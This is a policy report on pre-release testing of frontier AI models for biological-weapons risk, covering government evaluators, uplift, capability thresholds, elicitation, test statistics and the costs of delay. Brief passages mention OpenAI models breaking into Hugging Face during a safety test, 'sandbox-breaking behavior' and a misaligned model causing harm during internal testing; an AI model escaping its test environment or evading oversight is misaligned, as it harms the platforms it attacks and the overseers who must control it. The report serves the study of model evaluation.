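# Testing time before release: how long governments need to assess biological risk from frontier AI models

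## Who tests models before release, and what they look for

Pre-release testing means that people outside an AI company examine a new model before the public can use it. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some testers work for private firms or non-profits, and others work for governments, which want to know early whether a model would help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. Government testers have often had about a week with a model, but some of the most informative tests for biological weapons risk take months.

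### From training to launch

Developers build a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) writes on its Transparency Hub that this stage aims to make Claude behave in line with the company's written values for it. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

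Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability, so it matters which one a tester gets. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this checkpoint was stronger at AI research than the released model. For that skill, the mismatch was fairly harmless, because the testers saw more ability than the public would get. If the early checkpoint had been weaker, they could have missed abilities that the released model had.

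Work on safeguards overlaps with post-training, because safeguards include refusals that the developer trains into the model. They also include filters, monitoring and limits on access, which sit outside the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products that differ only in these safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, has filters that block most biology research tasks and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5.2 blocks less, and organisations must apply for it. Anthropic also adjusts the filters from version to version, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 had. Testing a model's capabilities is therefore separate from testing its safeguards, and safeguard testing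 has to wait until the safeguards are close to their final form.

The pre-release window is the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the model's release. It usually starts late, when the developer considers a checkpoint nearly finished. Meanwhile, the developer is running its own tests, tuning the filters and preparing the launch. It may also produce a newer checkpoint while the evaluators are still working on the old one.

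### The government evaluators

In the United States, models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it signed its testing agreements as CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's remit as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The remit does not include the power to demand a model or hold back its release.

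On May 5, 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which dated from August 2024 and which it had since renegotiated, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains, so five companies now take part. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives a fair idea of what CAISI can ask for:

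- access to models before release, and further assessment afterwards;
- versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers "frequently" provide;
- testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government.

The classified settings matter for biology because the questions that would best expose dangerous knowledge are themselves sensitive. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many dealt with biology or how long any of them took.

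Outsiders have little chance of finding out what the U.S. center looks for when it tests models. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests the most powerful models before release, including Mythos 5.2. The British government founded it in 2023 as a research body and said at the time that it was not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement. It can ask for any model versions and information it thinks it needs, but it cannot force a company to provide them and cannot stop a launch.

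On October 24, 2026 the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to research, testing new AI systems and technical standards. The same package included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

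The lab's stated purpose is defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a body that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Its mission does not include model testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million on top of the public money, largely as computing resources, credits for using their models and trusted access to them. Unless its remit changes, the lab will not contribute to testing models before release, whereas the £120 million for UK AISI might.

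The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory powers stronger than any held by CAISI or UK AISI. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, may require documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may request access to the model, including source code. It may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. But the Act does not require approval before launch, so a developer can release a model before the Office has finished, or even started, testing it. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the Act, covers most of what developers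 should do before release.

So none of these bodies can veto a release while its own tests are still running. The American government has, however, used export controls to interrupt access to models that had already launched. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, records that a directive stopped access to both models on June 12, 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* describes export restrictions that month as temporary and links them to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Neither mentions a biological test.

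The newer American rules do not fill the gap. An executive order of June 2, 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities, and the testing framework the White House completed in August is voluntary and concerns hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

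### What evaluators mean by biological risk

Evaluators mostly worry that a model might guide a novice with a basic technical background through making a known biological agent, or help experts develop a novel one with properties that no existing agent has.

Models are easier to test on known biological agents than on novel ones. Known agents have a scientific literature, so evaluators can write questions with right answers, or watch whether novices can complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. With a novel agent, there are no established answers to check against, so an expert has to judge whether the model's idea is new and whether it would work, and the few people qualified to do this are busy.

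**Uplift** is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. If 20% of students produce a workable plan for a harmless virology experiment using the internet alone, and 35% of a second group do so using the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that passes every biology exam but tells people only what they would have found anyway provides no uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* instead defines uplift as assistance beyond what the person already knows. That baseline is easier to beat than a person with a search engine, so it produces larger numbers.

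A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a different release decision. Anthropic, for instance, treats its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 as able to give a novice significant help with known weapons. This puts the model over a threshold, so Anthropic released it with automated filters that block requests for such help.

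**A helpful-only version** is a copy of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want one because when a model refuses a question, they learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have answered. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests how much refusals can lower a test score. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released to approved organisations on October 30, 2026, has the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less. It is not a helpful-only version, since OpenAI says it still refuses requests to make biological weapons. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for both models on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%,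 while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. An evaluator who could test only Astra, the public version, would have recorded a score 15 points lower for the same weights.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may be hiding what the model knows. For Rosalind-6 this score was 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of High capability, its second-highest level. The model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so the score is probably too high. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this guesswork because it rarely refuses.

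**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI used repeated attempts to get the 78.3% above, having the model try each question 32 times and taking the most frequent answer. Tools can also change a score. On the day it launched Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered Astra's published result on a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been run with web search and the models it was compared with had not. That single setting made only a small difference, but longer research tasks have many more settings to get right, and a low score after two days of elicitation may only mean that the evaluators had not yet found the good ones.

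### Where the leading models stand

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most detailed published findings, set similar thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the High threshold concerned novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold concerned experts and highly dangerous novel threats. A model also counted as Critical if it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a threat without human intervention.

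OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biological risk, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical, but for cybersecurity. On November 17 the company published a safety report for its newer model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for High and Critical, and also covers some exploratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one exercise that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using benign organisms, the model could complete alone. This is relevant to the second part of the Critical definition.

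Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and has not yet found that any of them reaches CB-2. Its confidence in the second finding has varied. In June 2026, Anthropic called the finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a revision to the threshold for novel weapons, so findings from June and November are not necessarily comparable.

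In November, Mythos 5.2 was again judged to fall short of CB-2. Anthropic had given expert teams 16 hours to work on research problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. In the scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Participants' guesses about what they would otherwise have managed are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

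thezvi agrees with the verdict but wants to know what result would have produced the opposite one. Without a figure fixed beforehand, evaluators cannot easily say how much testing would be enough to settle the matter.

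## What more testing time buys, and what it costs

When an evaluation ends, someone has to decide what to do with the model. Usually that is the developer, which has four main options:

- release the model with its ordinary safeguards;
- release it with stronger safeguards, such as the filters on Claude Haiku 5.5;
- restrict it to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6;
- hold it back until the developer has fixed a problem or learned more.

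Governments can press for a slower release even where they cannot order one. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI in June to stagger access to GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Developers also hold models back on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

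The right option depends on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether its safeguards work. A model below the threshold needs no special treatment on biological grounds. If a model is above the threshold but skilled testers cannot get past its safeguards, the developer can release it to everyone. If a persistent attacker can get past them, the developer may still be able to offer the model to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. If even that looks unsafe, the developer has to hold back the model.

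Evaluators need different tests for capabilities and safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from August 2026, describes one of each. The Bio Capabilities Index measures capabilities by combining a model's scores on several tests of relevant skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run lab machines. BioTIER tests safeguards by checking whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests when the user rewords or disguises them, and whether it still answers harmless biology questions. Refusals can lower a model's score on the index, so some newer models score below older ones in the same family. Refusals also lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's test.

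Extra testing time is most useful when the result could change the decision. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities (meaningful help with known weapons) and applies filters to them for that reason. Another month of measuring how much the models help novices would probably not affect their release. Spending that month attacking the filters, or testing whether the models reach the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, might affect it.

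It also helps to agree in advance how to respond to each result. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes how this worked in government. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president immediately. His team had already agreed to act if there were signs of sustained spread between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases, so he advised waiting. Panjabi thinks nobody has applied this discipline to AI and biology, and thezvi makes a similar complaint about CB-2.

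### What a clean result is worth

Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability (a false negative), which may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. They may also report a danger that does not exist or overestimate one that does (a false positive), which may needlessly keep a useful model from people. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time and better access reduce both errors, because evaluators can rerun tests and learn enough about the model to design better ones.

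With one to three weeks, they write, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems. They can run public benchmarks and try basic prompts, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, repeat failed runs or build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Most of these omissions make a model look weaker than it is, so a short test is better at proving danger than at ruling it out. For example, solving a hard virology problem shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may be due to either the model or the prompt.

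A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning over a threshold, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 10 would be dangerous. A test that catches half of those misses five, which pass along with the 90 safe models, so 5.3% of the 95 models that pass are dangerous. A test that catches nine in ten misses only one, so 1.1% of the 91 models that pass are dangerous.

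In general, if *p* is the chance before testing and *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

The weaker test only cuts the risk roughly in half, which is a poor return if people then treat the model as cleared.

The example assumes that the threshold is a clear line, that the evaluators tested the same model the developer releases, and that the 10% starting figure and the catch rate are known, though in practice both are guesses. Changing the starting figure changes the result a lot. If experts think the model is as likely as not to be over the line, there is still a 33% chance that it is after a clean result from the weaker test, and a 9% chance after a clean result from the stronger one. Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5 suggest that, for novel weapons, 10% may be too low a starting point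 for the leading models.

If the weaker test also flags 20% of the 90 safe models, it produces 18 false alarms alongside the five real ones. Evaluators then need time to investigate all 23, or the developer will restrict many harmless models. Running the weaker test twice may not help, since it could miss the same models for the same reason both times. A second test has to use a different method to detect the danger, and such a test usually takes longer to prepare.

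Longer windows can also make results less accurate. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model significantly during a window of 20 business days, the EU Code of Practice's minimum for most evaluations. The evaluators may then have a good understanding of a version that nobody will use.

### Why biology differs from cybersecurity

Governments have more experience acting on cyber test results than on biological ones. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, which they did. SecureBio presents this as a success, but one that depended on a single company's choice, and asks what would happen if a model made a similar jump in biological capability.

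Biological harm, unlike a cyberattack, requires physical work. A model can find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and carry out the attack on its own. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment and get the procedures to work in a laboratory. Panjabi judges that AI has not yet removed these barriers. An evaluator who tests a model only on a computer therefore sees only part of what determines the risk.

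A dangerous level of ability is also harder to define in biology than in cyber security. A cyber evaluator can set up a test network and see whether the model breaks in. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, as models give people more and more help with finding, designing, obtaining or modifying a pathogen or toxin. Panjabi is watching for three signs: someone without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, AI substantially reducing the hands-on experience that dangerous work takes, and someone ordering a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence from a supplier. Evaluators can look for the first two before release by studying people as they work with the model, but they would probably learn of a DNA order only after release.

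A third difference is that defenders can do less with an early warning about a biological risk than with one about a software flaw. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often repair it within days or weeks. People's lack of immunity to a new virus has no comparable repair, and developing a vaccine takes far longer than any testing window so far. Governments can tighten screening of DNA orders, which Panjabi wants them to expand, but they cannot build such a system in the few weeks before a model's launch.

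Software repairs also carry a risk, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was before users receive the fix. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser. The model GLM-5.3 used fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Still, users do eventually receive the fix.

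A cyber finding can be useful even if the model launches on schedule, because defenders can act on it. A biological finding is useful mainly for deciding whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs, so it loses much of its value if it arrives after launch, at least for a model the developer cannot withdraw.

SecureBio claims more than these differences support. Its essay calls biological risks inherently "self-replicating, offense-dominant". Toxins do not replicate, although SecureBio counts them among the threats, and some dangerous bacteria, such as anthrax, rarely spread from person to person. Whether the attacker has the advantage depends on the agent and on how well a country has prepared. The essay offers no argument that attackers always have it, and the materials, equipment and laboratory constraints it describes are obstacles to an attacker.

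SecureBio is also too confident in its forecast that biology will follow the same path as cybersecurity, which it infers from a plot of cyber scores against biology scores. If both sets of scores are rising, models are getting better at both sets of tests, but we can't infer from this when a novice with a model will be able to do more in a real laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk.

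SecureBio's own later work illustrates the gap. With RAND, a research institute, it analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study in which novices worked with AI models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that the novices were held back by more than their lack of hands-on skill. The result is only partly reassuring, because models have improved a good deal since 2025, and a better model can give fewer wrong answers even though it may not improve a novice's hands-on skill.

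These objections don't undermine SecureBio's main recommendation that governments arrange independent testing, comparable test methods and rules on access before they need them. Uncertainty about when a dangerous model will arrive is reason enough to do that.

### Models that can be withdrawn, and models that cannot

Most leading models are hosted, meaning they run on servers the developer controls and users reach them over the internet. The developer can monitor requests, tighten the filters or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also block individual users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Panjabi counts five such cases. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals.

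These cases do not show how many misusers went unnoticed, and a developer cannot take back instructions that someone has already saved. But a person with good instructions still has a lot of laboratory work to do, which leaves some time to notice and respond.

Developers have no such second chance with open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that anyone can download, modify and run these models. Users can train a model to stop refusing requests, and the developer's external filters and monitoring do not come with the download. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, other people will already have copies of the model.

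This changes how much testing is enough. In the worked example, a remaining risk of 5.3% might be acceptable for a hosted model with strong filters, if evaluators keep testing after launch and the developer has agreed to act on what they find. The same risk is much harder to accept for open weights, because a release that follows a false negative cannot be undone. Evaluators also cannot count on an open model's safeguards, so their assessment depends almost entirely on the capability result. The Manhattan Institute favours more American open releases, but it too wants models to pass independent risk evaluations first.

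### The costs of waiting

A model that can help with dangerous biology can usually help with useful biology too. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who previously built up model testing at NIST, describes the hope that AI will speed up the search for treatments for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Holding a model back for testing delays any such benefit to patients, as well as defensive work such as detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines.

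Developers can avoid some of the harm from delay by giving selected researchers access before the public. OpenAI, for example, has promised the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its most capable relevant models, according to the UK government's announcement. Similar access from the first day of testing would let defenders start early, but it would not help a university laboratory that no developer has vetted. People who want the model for programming or translation would also have to wait, unless the developer releases it with biology blocked and continues the biological tests. The safety of that release would depend on how well the filters work.

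If every model waits four extra weeks for testing, each model's benefits arrive about four weeks later. The delays do not add up from one model to the next as long as the developer keeps working on the successor during testing. They could add up if testing took up staff or computers that the successor needed. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations require more supervision by the developer's staff, who may have little time to spare.

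The other common objection is that delay helps rivals. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-week delay would be significant but would leave most of that lead, while a six-month delay could use up all of it.

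The lag also limits how long waiting can protect anyone, because a person with bad intentions can use an equally capable open model once one is available. Epoch's figure is an average across many abilities, and the lag varies by field. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months. Neither figure measures biology, so four months is not a reliable estimate of how long it takes an open model to match a closed one on dangerous biological tasks.

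Rivals may also gain less from a delay than these figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese developers learn from American releases, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If American companies hold new models for longer, Chinese developers also have to wait longer to learn from them. The article estimates that China is 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if its developers could not follow the American ones so closely.

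Much of this rests on rough calculations. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, worked out that the top American companies should be about 13 months ahead of their Chinese counterparts because they have about 16 times as much computing power. It then estimated that distillation lets the Chinese companies close half of that gap. ChinaTalk also concedes that ideas spread through theft, published research and gossip, which a delayed release does not stop. The argument is still a fair reply to the assumption that each week of testing shortens the American lead by a week. It is less help to an American company that waits while an American rival launches, so that company has a good reason to want the same rule for everyone.

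### Whether release is the right checkpoint

Some critics think that testing before release already comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that its developers did not intend. METR contrasts this with cars and toys, which it makes sense to test before sale because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. It wants companies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities before using them widely inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally before they offer them to anyone else.

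The argument became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a clever misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, to cause harm during training or internal testing.

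OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release.

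Hobbhahn's argument is about what a model might do on its own. It applies much less to misuse by outsiders, who cannot ask a model for help with a pathogen while only the developer's staff can use it. METR acknowledges in a footnote that testing before deployment can prevent outside users from abusing a model and prevent the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It calls such testing probably necessary, though insufficient. As for models acting alone, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one. Release is still the right checkpoint in most cases for biological misuse by outside users.

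Theft is the main exception. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters, even if the company never releases it. METR notes that withdrawing a hosted model doesn't reduce this risk. With capability tests during development, the company would at least know how well it needs to guard the weights.

Staged launches raise a different problem. If a developer gives 50 companies access a month before the public, those companies' employees are outside users too, and evaluators who plan to finish just before the public launch would be a month late. Biological results should be ready before the first companies get access, unless the developer's vetting and monitoring are strong enough to control the risk until testing is finished.

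Earlier testing, which METR argues for, helps even an evaluator who cares only about outside users. Evaluators can start testing capabilities on a checkpoint the company already uses internally, which leaves more of the final days before release for testing safeguards.

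## Biological tests that take days or weeks

Evaluators usually start with question sets, because software can ask the questions and score most of the answers. Agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, take longer to run and check. Expert red teaming requires specialists who have set aside the time, and safeguard tests can't start until the safeguards are ready. All four are much faster than trials with human participants, which take months.

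A prepared team can do much of this testing in a week. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Because it already had the tests, it was able to run four question sets, two groups of agent tasks and a test of refusals, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model.

### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with a focus on why experiments go wrong. It leaves out openly hazardous material. In the strictest version, the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and software checks the selection. Human experts average 22.1%.

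World Class Bio, another SecureBio set, has 96 questions about things only a handful of specialists know. The model answers in its own words, so a grader has to check each answer against a list of what it must and must not contain. The other two sets cover standard molecular biology and laboratory work with high-concern pathogens.

Before anyone can run such a test, experts have to write the questions, agree on the answers and take the test themselves, because a model's score of 50% is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The human scores are often based on few answers. Many of SecureBio's experts answered only some of the questions, and the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio had answered two questions.

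Running the questions probably takes hours, although Anthropic does not say how long in its system cards (the reports it publishes with each model). If a model needs five minutes per question and the evaluator can run 50 questions at once, asking all 322 virology questions ten times would take a little over five hours. Outsiders can check such details only if developers report them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a reporting framework called STREAM to see what they include and omit.

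GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any of the experts. This score shows that the model can give good written advice about a failed experiment, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow that advice in a laboratory. A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

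Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in tests. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails it is below the capability threshold. Passing means that the test cannot clear the model, but does not prove that the model is dangerous. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it is evidence of danger. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company released that model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds.

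The table gives scores from the Opus 4.5 card and two later ones, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 card also covers Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (expert average) | 47.7% | 48.3% | 47.0% | 57.4% |
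| Long virology task 1 | 80% | 84.5% | 79% | 77% | 81% |
| Long virology task 2 | 80% | 91.2% | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Creative biology questions | None (biologists scored 14% on a subset) | 52.4% | 60.3% | – | – |
| Short computational tasks | Lower bound on each of six | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – | – |

Anthropic sets no threshold for the creative biology questions because it does not know what score would be worrying. It treats them as a weak signal of whether models are improving.

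SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index is a quick way to compare a new model with earlier ones, and it has risen clearly over successive generations of models. But it would make a poor release threshold on its own. A model that got better at laboratory troubleshooting and worse at protein design could keep roughly the same index, though the change would matter a great deal to a novice. Evaluators also need the separate scores and refusal rates.

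### How precise a score is

If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. This is sampling error. The usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For 60 out of 100, the interval is about plus or minus 10 points, so the model's real success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 400 questions, the interval shrinks to about 5 points. An evaluator is unlikely to write 300 good virology questions during a one-week window, so the precision of the test is largely fixed before the window opens.

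On the 322 virology questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 scored within 1.3 points of each other, so the test does not show which of them knows the most virology. The margin for World Class Bio, which has 96 questions, is about 10 points.

SecureBio gives much smaller margins, such as 52.0% ± 0.3% for GPT-5.5 on the virology test. These are too small to include the uncertainty from choosing those 322 questions rather than others, so they presumably describe how much the score varied when SecureBio ran the same questions ten or more times.

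Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 68% on 100 questions. If the models answered different questions, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If they answered the same questions, and exactly one model was right on 20 of them, the margin would fall to about 9 points, which is still too wide for evaluators to be confident that the second model is better.

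None of these intervals accounts for differences in the model version or test setup. The April checkpoint of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for OpenAI's next flagship, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. A different checkpoint, different software around the model or a different way of counting refusals could explain the gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores.

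### Computational tasks for agents

In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a goal, a set of tools and usually a time limit. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio and two other firms. They cover the planning and laboratory protocols involved in acquiring a virus, and the model has to complete every part correctly. A score below 50% rules out significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and a score above 80% counts as evidence that the model can provide it. A score in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the first task and 90% on the second.

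The six short tasks come from Faculty, an AI company. They require the model to analyse and design biological sequences using standard research software and large databases. The model can earn partial credit, and staff from both companies then read its work. Before Opus 4.6, no Claude model had crossed the lower threshold on more than three of the six tasks.

To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on two tasks that use unpublished data. In the first, the model uses a small set of measurements to work out how RNA sequences relate to their function, then predicts and designs other sequences. Dyno has given this task to 57 skilled people since 2018 and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use per attempt.

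In the second task, the model predicts whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will still assemble. Each attempt could take up to 24 hours on one specialised chip. Anthropic tested each model eight times under each of five conditions, for a total of 40 attempts and up to 960 hours of chip time. An evaluator with 40 chips could test a model in a day, but one with eight would need up to five days. Anthropic does not publish time limits for the long virology tasks or the Faculty tasks.

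Checking the results can take longer than producing them. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening. The grading script gave Opus 4.8 credit for seven out of ten cases and the stronger Mythos Preview credit for none. Anthropic believes the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. The zero stood out because people expected Mythos Preview to do better. With an unfamiliar model, evaluators could easily mistake a similar error for evidence of low risk.

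Refusals also complicate scoring. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then submitted a partly correct answer, so evaluators have to read the transcripts as well as count the refusals.

Evaluators who are short of time may hand some of this checking to the model itself. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate that model and to analyse the results. Anthropic thinks this posed little risk here, but warns that teams may start to accept code they do not fully understand. Simple mistakes also get through. The Opus 4.5 system card wrongly describes that model's score of 84.5% on the first long virology task as exceeding Claude Sonnet 4.5's 89%.

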